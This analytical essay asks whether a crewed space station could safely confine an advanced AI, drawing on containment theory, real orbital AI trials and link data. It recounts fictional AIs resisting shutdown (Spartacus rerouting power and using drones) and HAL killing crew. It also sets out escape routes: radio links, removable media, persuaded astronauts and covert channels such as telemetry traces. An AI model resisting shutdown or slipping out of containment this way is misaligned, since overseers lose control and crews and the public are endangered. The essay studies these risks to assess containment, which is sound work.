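# Could an AI confined to a crewed space station be a safe and useful early deployment?

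## What would it mean to confine an AI to a crewed space station?

Confining an AI to a crewed space station would mean running an advanced system on the station's computers, with no connection to Earth's networks but daily contact with the crew, who live and work in orbit for months at a time. This would happen before anyone used the system more widely on the ground. The hope is that the station would keep any accident small and far away while people watched how the AI behaved with real work to do.

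No paper or essay appears to set this proposal out in full. The closest is a personal blog post, *Preventing Existential Threat from Artificial Superintelligence* (alby13, 2025), which proposes isolating a superintelligence on the Moon, powering it with a micro nuclear reactor and monitoring it from Earth. Commenters on internet forums have suggested moving data centres and mines off the planet, but without a worked-out plan. Anyone judging the station idea therefore has to piece it together from the theory of AI containment, the way real stations work, and a 1979 science fiction novel that explores a version of it in detail.

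### Confinement and its purpose

Confining an AI means restricting what it can sense, reach and send, so that it affects only a chosen part of the world. Researchers also call this boxing or containment. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of the idea, describes the function of confinement as preventing, detecting or otherwise controlling what passes between the AI and humans. A *channel* is any route by which information or influence passes, whether or not the designers intended it. Examples include a network cable and an astronaut who comes home with an idea that the AI gave her.

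The usual argument for boxing an AI starts with the need to test it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking. A prudent team would test such a system before using it, but if the system is as clever as its testers, the test itself may be dangerous. Some natural goals would give the system reasons to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet, or persuade its developers to do something unwise.

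Each of those hazards calls for a different kind of limit. The testers need instruments and records that the AI cannot alter, to guard against tampering. They need to prevent copying by closing every route by which the AI's *weights* could leave (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can use to run it). They also need to guard against persuasion by restricting who talks to the AI and how much any one persuaded person could do. A space station looks like a good way to prevent copying, but it offers no special protection against tampering. It may well make persuasion harder to guard against, since the people who talk to the AI cannot go home at the end of a shift.

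Specialists are mostly pessimistic about boxing as a permanent solution. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) judges it unlikely to succeed, and cites the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". It would be pointless because nobody could get any work from it or learn anything from it, so every useful box has at least one deliberate leak. The entry on boxing at LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, also expresses doubt that a box would hold an AGI in the long term, but allows that boxing may add some safety while people are still developing a system. A station could serve that more modest purpose by holding an AI for long enough to justify the effort.

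### What a station consists of

The International Space Station orbits Earth at a height of about 400 kilometres and usually has seven people aboard; China's Tiangong usually has three. Both consist of pressurised modules, which are sealed cylinders joined together, with solar panels outside for electricity. *Life support* keeps the air, water, pressure and temperature fit for the crew. It supplies oxygen, removes the carbon dioxide they exhale, and recovers water from waste and cabin humidity. Radio links, mostly through relay satellites, carry voice, measurements and commands between the station and *ground control*, the teams on Earth who monitor the station day and night and send many of the commands that run it. A return vehicle stays docked while the crew is aboard and doubles as a lifeboat.

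Although a space station is remote, it depends on cargo ships for food and spare parts, and on the ground for much of its routine running. At most, the AI alone could be cut off from Earth, because cutting off the station for long would put the crew at risk.

### Three versions of the proposal

People tend to picture quite different arrangements, and an argument that works for one may be useless for another, so it helps to distinguish three versions of the idea.

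The weakest is an *offline assistant*, a model on a local computer that advises the crew and controls nothing. Suppose a pump in the air system stops while the radio link is down. An astronaut describes the noise it made, the assistant finds the right page of the repair manual and suggests which valve to check first, and the astronaut checks it.

A *station operator* can directly command some of the equipment. For instance, when the solar panels deliver less power than expected, the operator might turn down heaters and postpone an experiment without waiting for anyone to approve each step.

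In a *confined trial*, the strongest version, the station serves as a laboratory for studying the AI. For example, a developer might have a model that it thinks is too risky to run on Earth. The developer would send the model to the station, keep it off the radio links, give it a share of the crew's work, and observe it for half a year.

Isolation serves a different purpose in each case. The manual-searching assistant runs locally because communication links drop out. Protecting Earth from it doesn't require putting it in orbit, since it may already run on laptops everywhere. The confined trial is the only case in which protecting Earth depends on how well the station contains the AI, and it is also the case in which the most can go wrong aboard.

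### Safe for whom, useful for what

"Safe" has two meanings here. An arrangement is safe for the crew if it does not raise their risk of injury or death by more than they and their agencies would accept. It is safe for Earth if the effects of an AI failure stay aboard the station. These aims can conflict. Shutting down the radio makes Earth safer from the AI but cuts off the seven crew members from the engineers who know their life support best. Bringing the crew home at the first sign of trouble is safer for them, but if the AI has spent months shaping their opinions, they may act on its influence after they return.

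"Useful" has two meanings in much the same way. An AI can be useful to the crew, by saving them hours or catching a fault early, or its stay can be useful as evidence, by helping people on the ground decide whether to trust it with more. An assistant that only looks things up might help the crew but provide almost no such evidence. A trial that repeatedly provokes the AI to see what it will do might be very informative, but it could also disrupt the crew's work.

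### Hogan's Janus

The clearest precedent is James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), in which a worldwide computer network, TITAN, runs much of civilisation in the mid-twenty-first century. One of its computers nearly kills people by carrying out a demolition job in a logical but quite unreasonable way, as a reader recounts on the novel's LibraryThing page. Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist, and his colleagues in government then have to decide whether TITAN may go on growing. In the text that Baen publishes online, their dispute comes down to whether the risks are acceptable, which they are unless such a system could devise an "unpullable plug", a way to stop people from deactivating it.

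They decide to find out somewhere other than Earth. In the Baen chapter on the station's layout, an officer describes Janus as a wheel 8,000 feet (2.4 kilometres) across, with towns, farms and lakes on the inside of its rim. A fully automatic factory and a plant that refines material from the Moon sit along its axle. A few thousand people, mostly soldiers, move in. A computer system named Spartacus runs their life support, power and transport.

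The planners see that switching Spartacus off would prove nothing, since a machine that has never faced a threat has no defences ready. They want to know how its defences would evolve, so they give it a drive to survive, then repeatedly switch parts of it off and on again so that it can register what happened. Another of the Baen chapters describes a bench test of that drive. Programmers give a computer two sets of tasks and tell it that one has priority, but they also build in an instinct to complete the other, which gets stronger each time a low-priority task is left undone. After twenty hours of free running, the computer has reversed the priorities, it ignores override commands, and only the off switch still works.

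Spartacus also controls small repair robots called drones. Frank Wescott, a sceptic on the team, tries to stop a machine tool that the drones maintain. He pulls out components and cables, removes the drive motor and puts an axe through the data line in the wall, but the drones repair everything. He finally succeeds by switching off the supervising computer, but on a large network any of thousands of other computers could have taken over. Dyer's reason for giving Spartacus the drones is that they stand in for the control over resources that some later system on Earth would have anyway.

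The safeguards come in stages, which Melvin Krantz, one of the project's leaders, explains at a briefing in the Baen text:

1. Cut power to the ten processing nodes that do Spartacus's highest-level work, and leave routine functions running, much as an unconscious body goes on breathing. The planners expect Spartacus to reroute power around the break.
2. Open a hand-operated switch through which each node's whole supply runs. Rerouting cannot get past it. If drones build a physical bypass, people tear it out.
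3. If Spartacus denies access to the switches, force a way in with special drones and other weapons.
4. Shut down by hand the solar plant that feeds Spartacus and everything it controls. A separate fusion plant, on its own circuit, keeps life support going through manual stations and ordinary computers outside the network.
5. Destroy the solar receivers with missiles from waiting ships, which fire automatically if contact with Janus breaks for any reason.
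6. Evacuate.

The first four stages, up to and including the solar plant's switches, each have some counterpart that people could build on Earth, but the missiles and evacuation that follow do not. The planners have agreed before the experiment starts that it has failed if they need either one, however many people get off alive. Few proposals for testing real AI systems set their pass mark so firmly in advance.

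Krantz thinks Spartacus is unlikely to come to treat people as adversaries, and a reader on LibraryThing finds the planners' expectations of it far too conservative. Synopses of Yukinobu Hoshino's manga adaptation, which may depart from the novel in places, show the stages failing one after another. When Dyer closes off the power pathways, Spartacus builds more, and when he physically disconnects the system, it sends drones, according to hobbyDB's *The Two Faces Of Tomorrow 04*. Later the drones tap straight into the fusion reactor, according to Key Collector Comics' *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #5*. In Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #11 (of 13)*, Spartacus has cut communication between the humans and put a barrier around its own systems. In Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #12 (of 13)*, the station is in danger of splitting in two, and a nuclear device is twenty-eight minutes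 from going off.

The loss of the reactor is the most instructive failure. Krantz had told the officers at the briefing that the fusion plant guaranteed they would win in the end. The plant was separate on the wiring diagram, but Spartacus had machines that could lay new wire, so the separation lasted only until Spartacus had a reason to join the two circuits. Krantz was also sure that a few thousand people could pull a system apart faster than drones could repair it, but a real station would have only three or seven people.

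Before launch, Kim, one of the programmers, also questions the design itself: "Why go out of your way to create an enemy?" Spartacus resists because its makers built it to resist. Containing it would be reassuring, since an ordinary system should be easier to contain. But if containment failed, people wouldn't know whether they had learned something about AI or only about the instinct they had built into Spartacus.

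The humans in the novel survive. According to the LibraryThing reader who found the planners too conservative, the last assault on Spartacus saves lives but misses its objective, and the danger passes because Spartacus comes to see people as fellow intelligences. No safeguard produces that outcome. The book shows how intelligent planners might reason about such a trial, and a reader can see where they assume what they set out to test. It is not evidence of what an AI aboard a station would do, because Hogan could as easily have written the opposite ending.

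HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, is a better-known but less exact precedent, because nobody put HAL aboard to confine it. The philosopher Dennett (2020) notes in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* that HAL has sensors and effectors all over the ship. It kills one astronaut outside and three more in hibernation, and refuses to open the door to another. Clarke, whom Dennett quotes, attributes this to a conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth", because HAL had orders both to inform the crew accurately and to hide the mission's purpose from them. On this account, HAL's conflicting orders led it to kill without the planted drive to survive that Spartacus has. An AI that operated a station and answered to both ground control and the crew could also end up with conflicting orders, even if nobody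 meant harm.

### The case for the idea at its strongest

There is a good deal to say for a careful version of the proposal, in which the AI starts as an offline assistant and gains control over equipment only as its record justifies it.

A crewed space station would give a developer worried about escape an unusually clear boundary, provided the AI could not use the station's data links. A program that escaped its controls in a data centre on Earth could easily reach banks, power grids and other data centres. An AI on the station would have no such targets within reach, and any robot it could command would be surrounded by vacuum.

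Confining the AI to a space station also exposes very few people to the risk. When a company releases a model to the public, it experiments on millions of users, most of whom have not thought about the risk. Astronauts are volunteers who can refuse the risk after hearing it explained. They train for years to deal with fire, leaks and failing equipment, and a vehicle home is docked a few metres away.

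Crews and ground teams already measure a station's air, power supply and temperature continuously, and they plan the working day in short blocks. Engineers could add recorders, outside the AI's control, to log every request it receives and every answer or command it gives. If the AI gave bad advice about a valve, investigators would know what it had been told, what it recommended, what the crew did next and what happened to the pressure.

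Finally, the AI would be doing real work. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, a problem that researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and many tests on the ground are easy to recognise because nothing in them has consequences. A failing pump in orbit has consequences for the crew, who want it mended and would notice within hours if the AI's advice was wrong. The work is also similar to what people might later want the AI to do on Earth.

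## What have AI systems done aboard space stations, and what more could one do for a crew?

Crews have worked with AI systems in orbit since 2018. Most of those systems answered questions or helped with paperwork, and a few steered small robots around the cabin for minutes or hours at a time. Their developers wanted to save the crew time and, in the later cases, to provide help that still worked when the radio link dropped out. None of the systems was put in orbit to protect Earth from it, so the trials provide little evidence about confinement, but they do provide some about whether an AI is useful enough to have aboard.

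### Assistants that talk and write

The first was CIMON, a floating robot with a face on a screen, which Airbus and IBM built for the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The German astronaut Alexander Gerst tried it aboard the International Space Station (ISS) on 15 November 2018. According to *AI Robot CIMON Debuts at International Space Station*, CIMON recognised his face, took photos and video, found its position with ultrasonic sensors, and talked him through a crystal experiment that students had designed.

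CIMON's replies came from Germany. Bernd Rattenbacher, who led the ground team in Lucerne, describes the route in DLR's *International Space Station* (2018). Gerst's words went by satellite to NASA and to DLR's control centre near Munich, then to Lucerne, then over the internet to an IBM data centre in Frankfurt, where IBM's Watson software interpreted them and composed a reply. Rattenbacher told The Engineer for *CIMON the AI based astronaut assistant gets working on the ISS* that the satellite leg took 0.4 seconds each way. CIMON was very far from being a confined AI, since it couldn't reply without the link.

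CIMON could not train itself and needed active human instruction, according to DLR's *CIMON back on Earth after 14 months on the ISS* (2019). Its successor, CIMON-2, also used the Frankfurt link to analyse astronauts' emotions. DLR hoped that this would turn the assistant into an "empathetic companion" (*CIMON-2 is on its way to the ISS*, 2019). This raises a further problem, which is that a crew might come to rely on such a companion.

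In the summer of 2024, the contractor Booz Allen installed a text-only language model on the ISS's Spaceborne Computer, which the computer company HPE (2024) had built from ordinary commercial servers. In April 2025 Booz Allen (2025) and Meta announced Space Llama, a version of Meta's openly available Llama 3.2 that they had adapted to handle technical documents and images. It needs no connection to Earth. An astronaut with broken equipment would ask it a question in plain English and get a short answer with a list of its sources, instead of searching through binders or waiting for the ground to reply.

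The companies tested Space Llama on 24 April 2025 and called it "fully functional", as Reim reports in *Booz Allen, Meta Test ‘Space Llama’ AI System On Space Station*. They placed it at level 8 on NASA's nine-level scale of technology readiness. Booz Allen also says that built-in safeguards guarantee the model will "never hallucinate", meaning it will never make things up. The company doesn't say how many questions it tried or who marked the answers, and no finite test could support a guarantee about every future question. The list of documents is better protection, because the astronaut can check the manual.

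China's Wukong AI reached Tiangong on a cargo ship in July 2025. *Tiangong space station taikonauts gain AI support* (2025), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a language model that its developers built on a Chinese open-source model and supplied with spaceflight standards. The day before a spacewalk in August, two of the three crew members asked it for their work schedule, and it returned links and guidance. One part of Wukong runs aboard the station and another runs on the ground for deeper analysis, so it too depends partly on the link to the ground.

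GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sber, went to the ISS on 27 November 2025 and works without ground servers. The cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov told the news agency TASS that it keeps a record of radio sessions, prepares messages for Earth and drafts reports. Mail.ru, which carried his account, adds that the developers adapted it to loud noise, the crew's many abbreviations, and Russian and English at the same time. In November 2026 a deputy head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos said GigaChat would become a full offline assistant, according to Sputnik's *Use of AI at International Space Station to Be Expanded* (2026).

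Kud-Sverchkov also said that this was the first time crew members had used a large language model aboard the ISS. If he is right, no astronaut had used Space Llama by then. Booz Allen's account is consistent with this, since it describes astronauts' use of Space Llama in the future tense.

The evidence on all three language models comes from the people who built or operate them, in two cases through state media. None of these accounts reports how many hours the model saved or how many answers it got wrong, and none includes a comparison with a crew that had no assistant. They do make it credible that a language model can run for weeks on a station and that astronauts will consult it before something as dangerous as a spacewalk.

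### Learned software at the controls of a robot

The best measurements come from Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses fans to fly around inside the ISS. In 2025 two research teams used machine-learning software to help fly it.

A conventional program called a solver normally plans a robot's path by starting from a straight line and improving it step by step until it avoids every obstacle and respects limits on speed and force. In *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) had the solver work through about 13,000 practice problems, then trained a small neural network to predict its solutions, so that the solver could start from a predicted path instead. The network takes in 20 numbers that describe the start, the goal and the obstacle, and returns 76 that describe a whole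 path. The solver still has to correct that path before the robot flies it, so a poor prediction should slow the planning rather than cause a collision.

On 13 February 2025, operators on the ground ran 18 trajectories aboard the ISS, each planned once from a straight line and once from the network's prediction. Starting from the network's prediction cut the average planning time from 2.6 seconds to 1.1 for movements with a turn, and from 14.3 seconds to 7.0 for obstacles like those in the training data. For unfamiliar obstacles, the time rose from 11.2 seconds to 12.7 because the network often predicted a path straight through them. In Stanford University's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* (2025), Banerjee describes the method as 50 to 60% faster, especially in harder situations. That holds for turns and familiar obstacles but not for unfamiliar ones, which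 are closer to what a crew would face in an emergency. All the obstacles were virtual, and the operators could abort any run.

The US Naval Research Laboratory gave its software more control. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained in a zero-gravity simulation using reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error guided by rewards. The controller replaced Astrobee's standard one and directly set how hard the robot pushed and turned.

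The team had about seven minutes aboard on 27 May 2025, enough for eight manoeuvres, and the robot completed seven. During its first attempt to dock, its position error passed a preset limit, and its software automatically gave control back to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then ordered a second attempt, which succeeded even though the signal to the ground had dropped out. The automatic handover is a basic form of *run-time assurance*, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller when its commands would take the system outside a safe range.

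The safeguard worked the one time it was needed during the flight, but the learned controller was less accurate than the standard one. Stewart concedes in GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space* that nobody has a good mathematical way to prove such algorithms correct, and such proof is usually required for controlling a spacecraft. Holding still is safe for a small robot in a cabin, but an air system or a thruster may have no equivalent safe state, and the rules for hazardous equipment are accordingly stricter.

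### Two systems still on the ground

NASA and Google have developed a Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant for crews that cannot reach a doctor. The developers graded it with the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, which medical schools use to assess students' clinical skills (Kelly, 2025, *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*). Physicians rated its diagnostic accuracy at 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain, according to the Jerusalem Post, which cites NASA presentations.

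A crew medical officer without a medical degree might well do worse than the assistant, but the figures don't include that comparison. The assistant's lowest score, 74% for flank pain, is the most worrying, since kidney stones can cause such pain and astronauts are prone to them because their bones lose calcium in orbit. At that rate, the assistant would mislead the crew about one time in four.

The early prototype needed a cloud connection. By June 2026, NASA was running the assistant offline on a ground-based twin of the Spaceborne Computer, as Tarre reports in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*. The published scores appear to come from the cloud prototype, and a model that fits on a local computer may do better or worse. The assistant has not yet entered service.

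The other system is a NASA and Google robot. According to reports from October 2026, it fetched a medical bag in 85% of trials, so it failed about one time in seven. That failure rate is a nuisance on a routine errand, but it would be a good reason to send a person if a crew member were having a severe allergic reaction.

| System | Model and hardware | Where it computes, and its links | Powers | Reported result |
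|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMON (ISS, 2018) | IBM Watson; 5 kg floating robot | Speech processing in Frankfurt, by satellite and internet | Talks, films, moves itself | Guided one experiment in its first session; 14 months aboard |
| Space Llama (ISS, 2025) | Adapted Llama 3.2; Spaceborne Computer-2 | Aboard, no link needed | Answers questions from documents and images | "Fully functional" in one test, by the companies' account |
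| Wukong AI (Tiangong, 2025) | Chinese open-source base model; hardware not stated | Aboard, paired with a ground model | Answers questions, finds procedures | Helped prepare a spacewalk; positive crew feedback |
| GigaChat (ISS, from November 2025) | Sber's GigaChat; hardware not stated | Aboard, no ground servers | Records radio sessions, drafts reports | In use; wider role planned |
| Learned planning (Astrobee, February 2025) | Small neural network with a conventional solver; Astrobee's processor | Aboard the robot; ground operators set the goals | Proposes a path for the solver to correct | 50–60% fewer solver steps for turns and familiar obstacles, no gain for unfamiliar ones |
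| Learned control (Astrobee, May 2025) | Reinforcement-learning controller; Astrobee's spare computing capacity | Aboard the robot; ground operators supervise | Commands force and rotation directly | Seven of eight manoeuvres; safe recovery from a failed docking |
| Medical assistant (ground) | Language and vision models; twin of the Spaceborne Computer | Cloud at first, now offline | Suggests diagnoses and treatment | 88%, 80% and 74% accuracy on three complaints |
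| NASA and Google robot (ground, 2026) | – | – | Fetches a medical bag | 85% of trials |

### What a more capable AI would add

Space Llama and Wukong help astronauts find the right page in a manual. This works if somebody foresaw the fault and wrote the page. The harder faults are those no manual covers, and crews now survive them largely because hundreds of specialists on Earth can stop their other work to help.

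In the classic case, Apollo 13, an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon in 1970, and the three astronauts retreated to the lunar lander, whose filters could not remove enough carbon dioxide for all of them. The main ship's spare filters were the wrong shape. Engineers in Houston designed an adapter from plastic, cardboard and tape they knew were aboard, tested it, and radioed the instructions to the crew, with a signal delay of a little over a second.

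A much more capable AI could do some of the work those engineers did. It would read the live measurements, compare them with drawings and past repairs, list the possible causes, and suggest whichever test would rule out the most of them at the least risk. It would need access to a great deal of data, but not the ability to command anything. An AI that only advises could therefore be far more useful to a crew than any present system, which is one reason to withhold control over equipment.

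The need for such help grows with the length of a mission as well as its distance. Suppose, for illustration, that a spacecraft suffers serious unforeseen faults at random, averaging one a year. The chance of at least one in a mission of *T* years is then 1 − e^(−*T*), which is 39% for a six-month stay on a station and 92% for a two-and-a-half-year journey to Mars and back. The station crew, unlike the Mars crew, can also go home the same day if the repair fails.

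Near Earth, the gains would come mostly from saved labour. GigaChat's record-keeping is a modest example, and an AI that planned the day, tracked supplies and answered simpler questions would free up time for both the crew and their support staff on the ground. Robots could save more. NASA has tested control software that passes cargo bags through a hatch and puts them into storage bins, and it hopes robots will take over routine tasks so that astronauts have more time for science. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a general-purpose robot control model from the company Physical Intelligence, built on a model of images and text and trained on data from many kinds of robot. An AI that combined such dexterity with good judgement about equipment might do repairs while the crew slept, though it would then be doing more than advising.

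Limited computing power may delay all this. Booz Allen stresses that Space Llama is small and that a station can spare little power and storage, and the Navy's controller had to run on whatever computing capacity Astrobee's own software left over. The most capable models run on racks of specialised processors in data centres. An AI worth confining would need much heavier hardware than any of the systems in the table, and the electricity and cooling to run it.

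### One fault, near and far

Suppose the unit that removes carbon dioxide from the cabin air shuts down, and the readings match nothing in the manual. The air will stay breathable for some hours. Finding the cause takes five rounds of testing. In each round, someone studies the readings for five minutes and proposes a test, and the crew spends five minutes carrying it out.

If specialists on Earth do the studying, each round also includes a signal trip in each direction. In low Earth orbit, with CIMON's delay of 0.4 seconds each way, the trips for five rounds add four seconds to the 50 minutes of work. With a delay of 20 minutes each way, as on a distant part of a journey to Mars, they add 200 minutes. An AI aboard that reasoned exactly as well and as fast as the specialists would avoid these delays and finish in 50 minutes in either place.

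Suppose the AI makes a mistake in the third round and tells the crew to dismantle a healthy pump. In low Earth orbit, specialists following along can object before the crew starts dismantling it. If the crew is so far away that messages take 20 minutes each way, advice given 25 minutes into the job reaches the specialists at minute 45. They need five minutes to study it, so their objection arrives at minute 70, but the crew finishes at minute 50.

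The crew could instead wait for Earth to approve each test that the AI proposes. That adds 45 minutes a round and makes the whole job slower than if they had left the AI out of it. They could also wait for approval only when a step would be hard to undo. If one step in five is like that, most of the saving survives:

| Arrangement | Low Earth orbit | 20-minute one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists on Earth diagnose the fault | 50 min | 4 h 10 min |
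| AI aboard, no outside check | 50 min | 50 min |
| AI aboard, Earth approves every test | 1 h 15 min | 4 h 35 min |
| AI aboard, Earth approves the one step that is hard to undo | 55 min | 1 h 35 min |

The example overstates the AI's advantage, because ground teams that work with a long delay would send a tree of tests, with instructions for each possible result, instead of one question at a time. They might then need two exchanges instead of five, which would reduce the signal travel time from 200 minutes to 80. The crew would also spend some time on tests that turned out to be unnecessary.

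The AI's advantage also depends on it being about as good as the specialists. A model that needed ten rounds where they needed five would still be faster far from Earth, but in Earth orbit it would waste the crew's time.

### Usefulness against outside oversight

The example suggests that an AI is most useful far from Earth, where its mistakes are also hardest to stop because outside oversight is slowest.

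People who work on space autonomy usually draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, argues that planned missions often exceed what continuous human oversight can manage, partly because of communication delays, and that AI is a practical way to cope. Banerjee likewise told Stanford University that robots far from Earth will need autonomy because people won't always be able to steer them from the ground. Both are right about the need for autonomy, but a delay that prevents people on the ground from steering a robot also prevents them from correcting it.

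When help is valuable because it is fast, an AI aboard the station saves one signal round trip for every exchange with Earth that it replaces. But an objection from Earth reaches the crew at least one round trip after the AI gives its advice. A longer signal delay therefore increases both the time saved and the wait for an objection, and nothing done on the ground can change that.

The argument doesn't apply to much of the useful work, though, because that work isn't urgent. If GigaChat drafts a misleading report, someone on Earth can correct it the next day. Some medical decisions can also wait. A crew member with flank pain can usually take a painkiller and wait for a doctor's opinion, even if it takes 45 minutes, so the assistant's 74% would matter less than it first appears. But if a lung has collapsed, the crew has to act right away on whatever advice it has.

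Oversight could also come from inside the spacecraft, as it did when the Navy's controller lost its authority over Astrobee without anyone on Earth intervening. Engineers can build in that kind of limit wherever they can specify in advance which actions are dangerous. They often can't do this for an unforeseen fault, so the crew has to judge the AI's advice.

I think a crew can need the AI's diagnosis and still be able to judge it, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. If the AI blames a sensor, an astronaut can swap the sensor and see whether the reading changes. The crew is less able to judge a diagnosis when the check is itself dangerous, or when only a specialist could follow the AI's reasoning.

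Outside specialists can watch an AI on a station in low Earth orbit almost as closely as one on the ground. But they can also do most of its job, so its advice in an emergency would add little except during gaps in the signal. A developer who wants to put an advanced AI there has to justify it by the routine labour it would save or by what people would learn from it.

Agencies could also test how the AI would perform farther from Earth. They could delay ground control's messages to the crew by 20 minutes while specialists monitored the AI's advice live and intervened if it became dangerous. The crew would know that help was only a second away, so they might accept advice that they would refuse near Mars. Even so, the specialists could record each time they wanted to interrupt, and work out how often an objection would have come too late if it had arrived 40 minutes later, after the round-trip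 delay.

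## How well does a space station isolate an AI from Earth?

A space station in low Earth orbit is in nearly constant contact with Earth, so specialists on the ground can follow an AI there almost live. The communication links carry data both ways, so an AI that could use them would be no more isolated than a networked computer on Earth. Isolation therefore depends much less on the station's altitude than on which links the AI's computer can reach and which links the crew could do without.

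### The ways off a station

Control centres around the world send commands to the ISS over a radio system called S-band. NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018), a book by the people who run mission control, describes it as the station's main link. S-band also carries two voice channels and the measurements that engineers use to monitor the station's equipment. It normally carries 72 kilobits a second up and 192 down, far less than a mobile phone. NASA gives the system its highest level of criticality, and during critical operations it keeps a second set of equipment ready that can take over in about 40 seconds.

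A much faster system, Ku-band, carries video, scientific data and the crew's email, internet access and phone calls. NASA's book lists its capacity as 25 megabits a second up and 300 down. In 2019 the agency doubled the downward rate to 600, according to NASA's *Data Rate Increase on the International Space Station Supports Future Exploration*. Researchers use Ku-band to log in to their experiments, or *payloads*, through a NASA gateway that checks who they are, as Cecil, Pitts and colleagues show. The signals pass through relay satellites and ground terminals to a control centre, so NASA could also filter them on Earth.

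Closing Ku-band would stop most research without putting the crew in immediate danger, but it would also remove a backup for the S-band link. NASA says S-band has failed more than once, leaving the ground unable to call the crew to ask for a repair. Controllers used Ku-band to send up the day's schedule, with a large banner added to ask the crew to phone mission control. The crew would also lose their private calls home, which NASA considers extremely helpful psychologically.

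Amateur radio is a smaller concern. Astronauts use it to talk to schools and hobbyists, and it carries voice and short bursts of data. But its signals do not pass through ground control, so anyone under the station's path with a suitable receiver can hear them. The crew could switch it off without losing much.

Visiting vehicles exchange radio signals with the station mainly while they approach, but the objects they carry matter more. Of the cargo ships flying when NASA published its book, only SpaceX's Dragon brought its load back to Earth. The others burned up on re-entry with the station's rubbish, which would have destroyed any discarded memory card. The ISS kept working after it lost three cargo ships within eight months in 2014 and 2015, so agencies can postpone a cargo ship for a while, but they cannot send away the crew's escape vehicle.

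What the crew brings back to Earth is harder to control than a radio. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a large AI model. A tube of cells or a crystal holds little readable data, but if the AI designed the experiment, somebody on Earth will open a product of the AI's work. The astronauts also return with their memories, their notes and anything the AI has persuaded them of.

| Channel | Capacity | Who controls it | Could it close without endangering the crew? |
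|---|---|---|---|
| Command and data radio (S-band) | 72 kilobits a second up, 192 down | Control centres on the ground, with some control by the crew | Only briefly |
| Payload links (Ku-band) | 25 megabits a second up, 600 down | NASA, with researchers logging in | Yes for research traffic, but the band is also a spare route to the crew |
| Crew email, internet and phone | A share of Ku-band | The crew places calls; the ground runs the link | Yes, at a cost in morale |
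| Amateur radio | Voice and short bursts of data | The crew | Yes |
| Visiting vehicles | Tonnes of cargo; limited radio data on approach | Each vehicle's control centre, jointly with mission control | Cargo can wait for a time; the escape vehicle has to stay |
| Removable media | Hundreds of gigabytes on a card | The crew, and whoever screens cargo | Mostly |
| Returning samples | Little readable data, but physical products | Researchers and agencies | Usually, at the cost of the research |
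| Returning people | What they remember and believe | The agencies and the astronauts | No |

### When the command link breaks

The ISS has accidentally lost contact with Houston several times, which gives some idea of how disruptive it would be to cut the link on purpose. In February 2013, a data relay system failed during a software update, and the backup computer could not communicate with NASA's relay satellites. The interruption lasted less than three hours, according to Physics Today's *NASA briefly loses communication with space station* (2013). ARRL's *International Space Station Experiences Loss of Communications with Ground Control* (2013) reports that Houston regained contact with the crew after about an hour and a quarter because the station passed over Russian ground stations.

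A power failure in Houston in July 2023 cut off commands, measurements and voice contact with the International Space Station for about 90 minutes. Controllers reached the crew through Russian equipment after 20 minutes, according to *NASA briefly lost contact with International Space Station after power drop*, and NASA restored its own link from a backup control centre in Alabama. The flight directors of Europe's Columbus laboratory explain in I'm Astronaut's *if you are to lose connection to Tim* (2015) that astronauts are trained to keep the station running when contact is lost.

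Gaps of an hour or two in contact with Earth don't show that a crew could manage alone for half a year. According to *Extreme Problem Solving II* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2022), more than 80 experts support an ISS crew day and night. The paper describes how they responded in December 2013, when a cooling pump shut down and roughly half the station's equipment was at risk of overheating. Within minutes, mission control had begun to restart the pump, while the crew carried on with its normal work. Engineers searched the history of a suspect valve in records that existed only on the ground, and controllers tried one remote workaround after another for several days. Astronauts eventually had to replace the pump on a spacewalk, and until they did, one more failure could have left the station with no cooling at all.

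These episodes also show how hard people have worked to keep stations in contact with Earth. Stations have spare communication links because a crew without any could die, but a box for an AI should have as few as possible. *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that developers may defeat an air gap, a physical break between a computer and every network, by making unintended connections to get around technical problems. In an emergency on a station, an astronaut's training might require her to do the same.

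### Leaks through things that are not channels

Closing every known channel would still leave channels that nobody has recognized. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to keep that data from the program's owner. Even if the program's messages and files are blocked, it can encode information in the amount of the bill for its work, if the owner receives that bill. It can also send a message through the pattern of when it is busy and idle, if an accomplice's program runs on the same computer and observes that pattern.

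Lampson calls routes of the last kind *covert channels*, meaning those "not intended for information transfer at all". They may be slow and noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through reliably as long as the program has any effect that the receiver can observe. A leak generally leaves no sign, so it is also harder to notice than bad work, which produces wrong answers.

An AI's computer aboard a station draws power and gives off heat. NASA has marked nearly 300,000 measurements for possible transmission to the ground, including battery levels and temperatures, and the S-band radio link can carry about a tenth of them every ten seconds. Even an AI with no access to a radio could therefore leave a faint trace of how much computing it was doing in the data that ground control receives. The trace does no harm unless someone on Earth knows how to read it. The most plausible reader might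 be another copy of the same model, because two copies could conceivably arrive at the same code without having agreed on it. Whether they would is an open question.

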